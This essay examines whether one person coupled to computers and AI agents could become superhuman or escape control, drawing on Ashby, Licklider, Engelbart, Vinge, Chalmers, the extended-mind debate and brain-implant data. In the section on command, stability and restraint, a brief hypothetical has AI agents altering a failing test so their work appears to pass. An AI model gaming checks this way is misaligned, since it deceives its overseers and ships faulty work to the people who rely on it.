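# Individual intelligence amplification: could one person coupled to computers escape control?

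## What is individual intelligence amplification, and who must control what?

Intelligence amplification means increasing what a person can work out and achieve by joining them to tools, rather than building a machine that works on its own. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956, and computer scientists took up the idea within a few years. In individual intelligence amplification, the gain goes to one person rather than to a team or a whole society. Some writers expect that gain to become very large. Vernor Vinge, in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, counted amplified humans among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. A person who can outthink and outwork everyone else might lose control of the machines or of their own judgement, or other people might be unable to stop them.

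Take a software engineer who has to translate a large program from one programming language into another. By hand this is a job for a team. She does it with forty AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal by using software tools, with little human direction. She splits the program into parts, writes down the rules for the translation and gives each agent a part. The agents edit files, run tests and edit again. She reads a sample of the work, finds that a dozen of them have handled errors in a way that will break under heavy use, rewrites the rule and sets them going again. (The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is a real case of this kind.)

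The engineer and her agents form a coupled system, meaning a person and the machines they work with, treated as one unit whose performance an observer can measure. For example, the observer can count how much working code the unit produces in a week, and how many faults it has, without deciding how much of the work was hers. When such a unit performs far above any unaided human, the person in it is an amplified individual. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses "coupled system" for a person and an outside object that interact in both directions and jointly govern what the person does.

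Their best example is the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio worked out these figures. They also found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape will fit, so part of the working-out happens on the screen. In tight coupling like this, information passes between person and machine so fast and so continually that neither does the task in separate steps. The engineer's coupling is much looser, because she instructs, waits, reads and instructs again.

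### From the notebook to the implant

Other tools for thinking fall on the same scale. A notebook is near the loose end, because its owner may not open it for a week after writing in it, and nothing happens on the page in between. A search engine responds in a moment, but the person has to stop, put the need into words, pick a result and read it. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce fitting continuations of whatever text it receives, so it can answer questions, draft a contract or write code. People use it through conversation, and each reply shapes their next request.

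Brain-computer interfaces offer, at least in principle, the tightest coupling between a person and a computer. These devices read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish invasive interfaces, which require surgically implanted electrodes, from non-invasive ones, which pick up brain activity from outside the head. Invasive interfaces give clearer readings but carry the risks of surgery, including infection and brain damage.

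An agent can do more than a chat with a language model, but it is less tightly coupled to its user, and so closer to a notebook, because it may run for an hour between instructions. A coupled system can therefore become able to do much more while the coupling itself gets looser.

Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of 32 keys takes five. Somebody who hits five such keys a second has a bit rate, meaning information passed per second, of 25 bits per second. Real typing carries less, since the letters in real words are far from equally likely. Bit rate measures how much information passes between person and machine, but it's a poor guide to how much gets done as a result. An instruction of 200 characters typed on those 32 keys holds at most 1,000 bits, yet it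 may set off a day's work by forty agents.

### The removal test

A simple test of whether the engineer is amplified, or has automated her job and now only watches, is to remove her and see how much worse the result gets.

Let S be what the person and machines achieve together, P what the person achieves alone, and M what the machines achieve alone. Then S − P is what the machines add, and S − M is what the person adds. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. That is good evidence that the tool matters, but it doesn't show how much the person adds. A night watchman who switches on an automatic bakery has a huge S − P, since alone he could bake perhaps a few dozen loaves. But his S − M is about zero, because the bakery would make just as much bread if he went home once the ovens were running.

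The test is useful only if we hold the goal fixed and remove the person from everything that comes after it. Otherwise every case passes, because a person always had to choose the goal.

If the engineer goes home, the agents keep producing code, and the output may look healthy for a day or two. But nobody notices that the rule for handling errors is wrong, so the same fault spreads through every part of the program, and the finished translation fails in use. S − M is therefore large, which makes this a case of amplification. Theodore, a character in Erler and Müller's chapter, wants his savings to grow for retirement but doesn't want to learn how to invest. He leaves most of the decisions to a trusted financial adviser, which might be an AI system. Erler and Müller think he deserves no criticism for that, and it's hard to disagree. But if he delegates every decision, removing him once he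 has stated his goal doesn't change the portfolio, so he has automated his investing.

Whether a tool amplifies a person or automates the work depends on how large a task one considers. Erler and Müller observe that a calculator doesn't improve anyone's mathematical ability but relieves them of the need to do the sum. The calculator automates the sum, but it amplifies a structural engineer who is checking whether a bridge can stand, because she has to work out which sums will show that. The answer can also change over time. If next year's agents catch the faulty rule unaided, the software engineer's share shrinks even though she does exactly what she did before. She might not notice, because she would see only the output going up.

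### Whose ability is it?

Passing the removal test shows that the system needs the person, but the ability may well not belong to her on Erler and Müller's account. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that changes how a person functions. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", also covers tools that only improve a person's decisions or mental performance. On this account, an engineer with forty agents would be no cleverer than she was without them.

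Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's thinking can extend beyond the body. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, they say, it should also count as thinking outside it. Their example is two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address does for him what the stored memory does for her.

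They then vary the case with Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. The two men believe different things only because of what each has written down.

One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms the belief about 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could also say Inga first believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes Inga this way because she simply uses her memory, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way out of long habit.

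They don't want every handy object to qualify, so they pick out four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where its contents would be relevant.
- The information in it is available to him without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the last of these features arguable, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They don't think a slow link to memory rules out belief. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, but who still plainly believes what she can retrieve. Clark's later book *Supersizing the mind* sorts some cases by the four features. The notebook counts, and so would a neural implant, but a book on the shelf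 at home doesn't. Looking things up on Google from a phone doesn't count either, because the user doesn't accept the results automatically and hasn't endorsed them beforehand.

The engineer's agents fail the same criteria as Google. Their code is new to her, so she can't have endorsed it in the past, and if she is competent, she doesn't accept it automatically either. She could bring the agents closer to being part of her mind by no longer checking their work, but that kind of trust can also leave less for her to do. Erler and Müller describe a similar case in which Theodore always has an AI adviser on moral questions to hand and accepts its advice without hesitation. On the extended mind thesis, one could argue that Theodore is reasoning when the adviser reasons about ethics, but by the removal test, the flesh-and-blood Theodore contributes nothing.

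### The pencil and the mathematician

The best-known objection, which Adams and Aizawa make in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that interacting closely with a mind doesn't make a thing part of that mind. They call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. They joke that if asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would have to answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Nerve cells, similarly, are coupled to the muscles they drive but aren't part of them.

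Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process itself, and they propose two marks of a cognitive process. It has to involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention, unlike the ink in Otto's notebook. It also has to run on the sorts of mechanism that psychologists find in brains. Human memory, for instance, has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the most recent items on a list. They offer this as a claim about how the world happens to be, and concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

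Clark replies that it would be just as absurd to say that one neuron in a monkey's visual cortex sees a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey, yet nobody infers that the neuron has no part in the monkey's seeing. The question for him is whether coupling lets the address in Otto's notebook guide Otto's reasoning as a memory would, not whether it makes the notebook a thinker. He uses invented cases to argue against the two proposed marks. Martians who stored pictures of printed pages in their biological memory and read them later would be storing purely conventional signs, yet we would hardly deny that the pictures were part of their minds. And a creature whose recall had none of our quirks would still remember things.

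Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, goes further and says that defenders of the extended mind should accept the charge. Their thesis is that the right sort of coupling makes something part of a cognitive system, so calling this a fallacy only restates the disagreement. She adds that nerves may not be part of muscles, but both belong to one neuromuscular system. She also requires that the link be reliable and that the person's output come back as input that drives their thinking, as it does for someone who thinks by writing.

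The joke about the pencil fails against these replies, but the underlying disagreement remains, because Adams and Aizawa classify processes by their inner workings and Clark classifies them by what they do. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributed much of the dispute to misunderstanding but allowed that it included a couple of real disagreements. Measuring the engineer's output won't settle those, because the result will be the same whoever is right.

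In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher take a position in between. They deny that the argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but hold that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Forty agents seem unlikely to meet that standard, because if the translated program loses a customer's records, only the engineer answers for it.

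### Command, stability and restraint

To say that an amplified person is "out of control" could mean any of three things.

Command is the person's ability to direct, understand and correct the machines in the coupled system. Stability means that the amplified person keeps sound judgement, and values they would have endorsed before amplification. Restraint is the ability of other people and institutions to check that person.

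The engineer can lose any one of them and keep the other two. Suppose some of her agents can't make a test pass, so they alter the test. She has too much code to read and the reports look fine, so she ships a program that doesn't do what she thinks it does. She has lost command of her agents, but her judgement is as sound as before, and her employer could still close her account that same day.

Or suppose the agents do exactly what she says and her employer can still close the account, but two years of being faster than everyone around her have changed her. She now dismisses her colleagues' objections and tells the agents to bypass their reviews, which would have appalled her two years ago. In this case stability has failed, and good command makes things worse because the agents carry out her bad decision faithfully.

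Finally, suppose she leaves the company and runs the agents on computers she owns, in a place where no regulator has authority over her. The agents obey her, she understands what they do, and she is as sane and decent as she was on her first day at work. But this is a failure of restraint even if she never does harm, because nobody could cut her off if she decided to.

A brain-computer interface would make the lines harder to draw in practice. Erler and Müller ask whether an implant might act on an "automatic" thought over which its user had little or no control. An order could then come from her own brain without her being in command. If the device also writes to the brain, attackers who took it over could interfere with her thinking directly, which threatens stability. The extended mind thesis, if right, also complicates restraint. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's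 environment may sometimes carry the same moral weight as interfering with their person. Cutting off an amplified individual's machines might then be more like injuring them than confiscating their property, and would need a correspondingly better reason.

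## Why might one person with computers become superhuman?

Most of the case that computers could carry one person beyond any unaided human comes from five texts from between 1956 and 2010. The texts give different reasons, and some claim a much larger advantage than others. Most also assume that the human half of a coupled system will remain worth building on as the machine half improves.

### Choosing what does the choosing

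Intelligence tests, as Ashby pointed out in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), had turned up few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought that waiting for a genius to solve society's problems was as misguided as a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves would have been. Physical work changed when engineers tapped the power in coal. A workman of Ashby's day might have a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby reckoned, would give its user an IQ of a million. (An IQ records where someone stands among other people, so nobody can really multiply it like horsepower.)

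To amplify intelligence, Ashby needed a quantity he could measure at both input and output, and he chose selection. Producing possible answers is easy. A child doodling symbols will sooner or later write a true trigonometric equation. If we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces the same equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will write false equations just as readily, and learning mathematics mostly means learning not to write them. On this view, we should admire geniuses for how well they select from the possible answers.

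Ashby's argument then runs as follows:

1. Solving a problem means selecting an acceptable answer from all the possible ones.
2. A small selection by a person can set off a much larger selection by a machine.
3. The machine can finish its selection in a reasonable time.
4. So people of ordinary intelligence can get answers to problems that are beyond any human intellect.

Ashby explains by analogy why the second premise doesn't require getting something for nothing. He imagines a medieval engineer objecting that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in, and answers with the example of a stoker, who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is conserved, because the coal supplies the energy that runs the factory and the stoker only has to move the coal.

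Selection can work in the same two stages. Suppose a man has forgotten the combinations to two lockers, each with a lock of four dials numbered 0 to 9, and he owns a machine that can turn the dials. He tells it to open the left locker, which is a choice between two, or one bit. The machine then has to find one setting out of 10,000, so his one-bit choice leads to a selection of about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) by the machine. In Ashby's own example, a man chooses between two plumbers he knows, and his secretary then finds the plumber's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of 15.6 bits.

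The secretary gets the extra bits from the directory, and the machine gets them from the lock, since each attempt shows whether that setting works. Ashby generalized this in another paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, where he argued that neither a brain nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. The man's own bit still only decides between two lockers, so if his watch is in neither, no skill at turning the dial will find it.

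Ashby's Homeostat was a small working machine with four needles. Whenever the needles didn't settle at the centre, it changed its own internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby hadn't worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed. That supports the second premise, though only for a task where success is very easy to recognise.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, and Ashby spent the whole second part of his paper on it. The machine may need 10,000 attempts if the locker stays shut until all four digits are right, but at most 40 if each dial clicks when its own digit is right. In Ashby's example, there are a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, and testing a million per microsecond would make practically no difference. Finding each component's value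 separately takes 100,000 trials, or little more than a day at one per second. So the amplifier works on problems that can be divided into parts and solved separately. Ashby thought this was often true of social and economic problems, because many of the quantities in them stay constant for a while, so the others can be treated separately. He admitted that nobody had explored this adequately, and he claimed only that the method might succeed.

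The argument also depends on the unstated premise that someone can write a test which only good answers pass. A police state could pass Ashby's sample test for a society, which requires fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year.

Ashby says that once the designer has built the machine and connected it to the problem, the rest happens automatically as far as the designer is concerned. The designer could leave at that point without affecting the result, so by the removal test he has automated the work. Ashby explains how one person might obtain superhuman answers, but in his account that person plays no part in finding them.

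### Licklider times himself

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted the person to keep working on the problem alongside the computer. Computers in 1960 solved problems that someone had fully formulated in advance. Licklider asked the reader to imagine directing a battle that way, formulating the problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer, and receiving twenty feet of paper covered in numbers next week. He thought many problems were too hard to formulate in advance, and that people would solve them faster by trial and error with a computer that pointed out flaws as they went.

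In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) describes tracking his own working time in the spring and summer of 1957, because he could find no study of how technical people spend their thinking hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, and no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

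From this he drew a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle unlikely situations that nobody had programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

Licklider's argument has three premises: experts spend most of their thinking time on clerical preparation, machines can do that preparation better, and people do the remaining work better than machines. He concluded that if a person and a computer could also exchange work quickly enough, the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

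The first premise is based only on Licklider's own work over a few months, and he said he hoped he wasn't typical. If he was typical, and a machine could do all the clerical work instantly, a 100-hour project would take him 15 hours, making him about 6.7 times as fast. If explaining what he wants to the machine takes another five hours, he would be only five times as fast. A researcher that fast is formidable, but other people could match them by hiring four colleagues. For a much larger gain, the machine would have to take over some of the 15 hours Licklider spent thinking.

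This sum may underestimate how much Licklider would have gained from a computer. He also noticed that he had been choosing what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Without that obstacle he might have asked better questions, and a record of hours can't measure that improvement.

The third premise matters most, and Licklider expected it to fail eventually. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

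In *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy discusses the idea that augmentation may be a temporary stage before full automation, yet last long enough to be worth thinking through. He also observes that the progress in AI that Licklider cited does not hold up in hindsight. Licklider had been impressed by a program that proved plane geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and by another called the "general problem solver". Licklider expected the machines sooner than they came, so the period of augmentation lasted decades longer than the Air Force had estimated.

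### Engelbart ties a pencil to a brick

The 6.7 in that sum rests on the assumption that the job stays the same once the clerical part has gone. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for the computer mouse, thought the job itself would change. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued that the thing to improve is a human together with language, artefacts, methods and the training to use them, which he called an H-LAM/T system, after the initials. People drive through traffic or write an important memo in small steps that their culture has taught them to put together, rather than with bare human abilities. A new tool can change which steps are worth taking.

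He illustrates this with an imaginary writing machine, a fast electric typewriter with a stylus that copies any line the writer passes it over. At first it merely saves retyping. Then the writer notices that reordering a draft is now easy, and starts to pour out first drafts in any order. That lets him follow a more complicated line of thought, which makes it worth keeping files that would previously have been too much trouble, and these allow more complicated methods again. One improvement has spread through everything he does. (Anyone who uses a word processor has lived through some version of this.)

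Engelbart argued that a person's effectiveness comes from the whole system, that people can redesign most of that system even though basic human abilities stay the same, and that a change in one part makes further changes worthwhile in others. He concluded that deliberate redesign could raise a person's effectiveness far faster than waiting for new products to reach the market. This conclusion depends mostly on the third claim, because without it redesign yields roughly the same result as Licklider's sum.

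Engelbart wanted evidence that the tools we use for handling symbols shape how we think. Building a much better tool would have been difficult, so he made a worse one by fastening a pencil to a brick. The writer then copied out "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." The times in *Augmenting Human Intellect* are:

| Way of writing | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 |
| Ordinary pencil, joined-up writing | 20 |
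| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 |

The brick made writing more than three times as slow. Writing larger recovered some of the speed but used more paper, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart asked what our civilisation would have been like if this had been the best pencil available. He thought governments and merchants would have kept different records, and fewer people would have bothered to write out a long argument or try out a difficult idea. *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024) quotes a later talk in which Engelbart explained that it is only by chance that the size of our bodies and tools lets us write as fast as we do.

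This is weak evidence. The test measured how fast someone could copy a sentence, and Engelbart imagined the consequences for thought. He claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation". Making a tool worse also doesn't show what happens when we make it better, because some other limit may become the constraint. His own figures give this some support. The typewriter was faster than the pencil by nearly the same factor as the pencil was faster than one tied to a brick, yet it would be surprising if typists had ideas that people with pencils couldn't reach.

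But Engelbart didn't expect to increase anyone's native intelligence, so he first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification". He later accepted it on the understanding that the whole system has the amplified intelligence, and that the system need only show more intelligence than an unaided human could, as an accountant with a ledger does.

### Vinge's easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set the standard much higher. He had in mind minds that would drive progress faster than humans could follow, and Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, lists four ways in which they might arise:

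- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces become so intimate that we may reasonably consider the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for the network and interface routes, which he contrasted with the AI projects that people usually imagined. He thought it very likely that amplification was the much easier road. His reasoning, with one step filled in, is:

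1. A road to superhuman intelligence is easier if its builders have to understand and reproduce less of the human mind.
2. To build an AI, people would have to figure out what they really are and then build machines that are all of that.
3. To amplify a person, they can start from a mind in which the hardest problems are already solved.
4. So amplification is easier than pure AI.

He added precedents from biology, such as Lynn Margulis's argument that partnerships between organisms have driven evolution, but presented them as conjecture. He also guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He may well have been right, but such tests are meant for people without workstations, and full marks would be little evidence that the pair could do original science.

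The argument depends on the second premise, because starting from a working mind is much less of an advantage if people can build an AI without understanding their own minds.

Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has over 57,000 years of thinking time in three weeks to plan an escape. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight, and Vinge suspected that a strongly superhuman mind would be above ours in a similar way.

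Ashby's example of a thousand components shows why the difference matters. Testing a million million combinations a second would make almost no progress, but someone who sees that the problem can be split into parts and solved separately can find the answer within a day. More speed won't help a searcher who would never see that.

An engineer with forty agents is, if anything, closer to the weak kind of superhuman. She gets through a team's work in a fraction of the time, but unlike Vinge's prisoner, she still reads and decides at the same speed as before. To be strongly superhuman, she and her agents together would have to reach insights that no team of people could reach with more time. Agents might bring her such insights one day, but she would have to understand them well enough to use them, which a dog could not do with human insights.

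### Can the improvement feed itself?

Any very large gain probably has to come from recursive improvement, which means using improved tools or minds to make the next improvement, so that gains feed further gains. The statistician I. J. Good described this for machines in 1965: a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an explicit argument:

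1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is that, then soon afterwards there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

The second premise holds if people produce the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming is extendible because programmers can improve nearly any program. Machine learning is too, because researchers can improve the learning procedure or run it longer. Reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, since Chalmers notes that improving the act of conception doesn't produce more intelligent babies.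 Copying a human brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible, because a more faithful copy is still a copy of the same mind.

People might also exceed human-level intelligence by improving an existing brain through genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants. Or they might surround it with ever better technology, until the resulting extended mind far exceeds the brain alone. Chalmers counts such mixed systems as AI if they are intelligent enough, so in his terms an amplified individual could be the first system above human level. That person might then find methods of enhancement that nobody else could find, and begin an intelligence explosion.

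He doubted that she would get very far with it. As long as the system depends on a biological core, brain tissue limits its speed and the brain's architecture may limit what it can grasp. So he expected such enhancement to be "at best a first stage", after which someone would do without the biological core or design a new system.

Chalmers considers his most crucial assumption to be the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows nearly elevenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers grants that this assumes a sensible measure of intelligence, which critics dispute. He also says the thesis might fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain allows only 5 per cent at the next step, then 2.5, and so on. The gains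 would then never stop, but they would total about 21 per cent.

A coupled system looks much more like the failing case, as Licklider's hours can illustrate. Suppose that in his 100-hour project a machine does the clerical work, initially in 85 hours, and the person does the remaining 15 hours of work. Doubling the machine's speed makes the pair 1.74 times as fast. The second doubling makes them a further 1.59 times as fast, the third 1.41 and the fourth 1.26. However fast the machine becomes, the project never takes less than the person's 15 hours.

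Engelbart could reply that nobody with such a machine would keep working in the old way. That's fair, and changing how people work is the best hope for sustaining the gains. But there are only a few ways to get around the 15 hours. The person could think faster or better, within Chalmers's biological limits, or choose projects in which each hour of human thought achieves more. Or the machine could take over some of the thinking. Machine builders can keep increasing the machine's share, which leaves the person less and less to do.

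### What is left for the person?

In the notation of the removal test, the person adds S − M, where S is what the coupled system achieves and M is what the machines achieve alone. Better machines raise M, so the person stays worth building on only if better machines also raise S by at least as much. This happens when the person supplies something the machines lack and the machines increase its effect.

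Language models can now do some of the duties Licklider expected people to perform. He thought people would remember that someone had done possibly relevant work in 1947, and have an idea which journal it was in. A language model can now often do that, though it may make up the journal. He also expected people to suggest hypotheses and mechanisms, which language models do with uneven results. People seem most likely to keep the duties of choosing the criteria and judging the outcome.

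A person's contributions to a coupled system may remain valuable for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Ashby's machine might find a society that passes all three of his tests and is horrible to live in, and someone would then have to say that this isn't what they meant. People often discover what they want only by seeing what they asked for, and a far more intelligent machine would still have to learn that from them, or at least predict it accurately. So a person could keep adding a great deal to the system as the one whose wishes it serves, long after they stopped adding anything to its reasoning. It would be odd to call that person superhumanly intelligent, though, because they would be more like the owner of a superhumanly intelligent system.

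### Which road came first?

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his dates may yet turn out right. His ranking of intelligence amplification ahead of AI as the easier route has held up less well. The large recent gains in what one person can do with a computer have come from AI research, through language models and the agents built on them. These gains did not first require an interface so intimate that person and computer thought as one.

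The premise that failed is that we have to figure out what we really are. Training gives a language model abilities that its developers didn't design and can't fully explain. Chalmers had already argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or forethought, people should in principle be able to produce intelligence without first understanding it. He listed machine learning among the likely methods, although he wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

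Building on a person has also proved difficult. The human brain may already have solved the hardest problems, but nobody can revise its solutions as a programmer revises a program. Vinge, who recognized part of this difficulty, thought that adding a high-capacity connection to the existing paths in an adult brain would be vastly harder than making a simple link, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

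For a single person, AI came first and amplification followed. The engineer has forty agents because researchers made progress on AI, which Vinge thought was the harder route, and if she can do twice as much next year, it will most likely be because someone has improved the agents. Vinge was arguably right about his second route, the network together with its users. He counted the internet as intelligence amplification and thought it was advancing fastest of the projects he listed. It came before language models and gave their developers much of the text they needed. If a billion people with search engines are an amplified intelligence, then amplification came first and helped to produce AI, though it amplified nearly everyone at once.

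## Would a direct link to the brain raise the limit?

When the person is the slow part of a coupled system, an obvious remedy is a faster connection to the machine than a keyboard. Elon Musk has given this as the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote him in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and disagree. They think a person who could send messages straight from the brain would have hardly any more to send. Pugnet (2026) is closer to Musk. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, he argues that keyboards and screens are too narrow a channel for directing AI, and that a wider one could keep people in charge of it.

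### From neuron to keystroke

Neurons signal in brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the fastest implants for paralysed people, surgeons place fine electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, and each electrode picks up spikes from nearby neurons. Software measures this activity many times a second and passes the results to a decoder, a program that guesses from the pattern what the person is trying to do. To train the decoder for a particular brain, the user attempts a series of movements on cue, and the program learns which activity goes with which attempt. It can then guess the movement from the activity alone and send the computer a command, such as moving a cursor or typing a letter.

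Smithsonian Magazine describes a typing implant of this kind. Two people attempted 30 different finger movements, each standing for one key on a virtual keyboard. One had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and the other had a spinal cord injury. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the one with the spinal injury reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The participant with ALS typed more slowly.

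Such a device detects attempted movements, and its designers have fixed beforehand what each movement means, so it is a long way from reading thoughts in general.

### How fast are the implants?

To test cursor control, researchers often ask the user to select one highlighted cell after another in a grid. The usual formula for the bit rate B is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

where N is the number of cells, C the number of correct selections, W the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. If W is larger than C, the rate counts as zero. Each wrong selection cancels a right one because somebody typing would have to spend another selection on deleting it. One cell comes off N because a real keyboard would need it as the delete key.

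Suppose a user working on a 30-by-30 grid makes 64 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in 60 seconds. N is then 900, and log₂ 899 is about 9.8. Subtracting the 4 errors leaves 60 net selections, or one per second, so the score is about 9.8 bits per second. On a 6-by-6 grid, the same selections would give only about 5.1 bits per second, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the grid.

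Three participants in a 2017 Stanford trial reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 in July 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, although only 15 per cent of his electrodes were still active. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports the company's claim that several of them had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that one had exceeded 10 within his first week.

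Neuralink supplied these figures itself, without error rates, and the comparison with a mouse depends on the test. In a different pointing test, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* recorded only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse. Even so, some paralysed people now seem able to point about as fast as anyone else. That is a great achievement, but it doesn't make them faster than an unaided human.

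Text is slower. Zheng and Meister count five characters per English word and about one bit per character, because the letters in real words are predictable. The table applies these figures to several ways of producing text, ignoring errors.

| Way of producing text | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, 2024 | 32 | about 2.5% | 2.7 |
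| Neuralink's own figure | 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | about 24% | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Presenter talking to an audience | 160 | – | 13 |

Speech implants decode attempts to move the lips, tongue and jaw, and use a language model to choose likely words. The 2023 results come from one participant with ALS at Stanford, and the 2024 results from another at the University of California, Davis. The faster system got nearly a quarter of its words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. Neuralink's goal is 140 words a minute, close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

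Different ways of counting bits can make a typing implant and a cursor implant look further apart than they are. The typing participant wrote English at 110 characters a minute, or 1.8 bits per second. Counting every keystroke as a free choice among 30 keys, as the grid formula nearly does, would put the same typing at about 9 bits per second.

Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports a much higher rate for its Connexus implant: more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. But this was a preclinical benchmark of how much information the device could extract from neural activity, and nobody was composing messages at that rate. The company cautions that the benchmark can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

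*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) helps interpret such a number by distinguishing the raw signals a device can record, the brain states that software can recognise in them, and the messages that a person has chosen and confirmed. The amount of information shrinks at each stage. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided against saying it. An interface that sent every active word would have a high bit rate, but it would send words the person didn't mean to send. More electrodes can make the decoder more accurate, but they don't make the person choose the next word any sooner.

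### Putting information in

All of these results come from reading the brain. Writing to it has gone less well, at least when the information is complex. Implants for certain kinds of blindness use electrodes in the eye to stimulate the cells that feed the optic nerve, based on the image from a video camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of effort, everyone with such an implant remained legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving abandoned hardware in patients' eyes.

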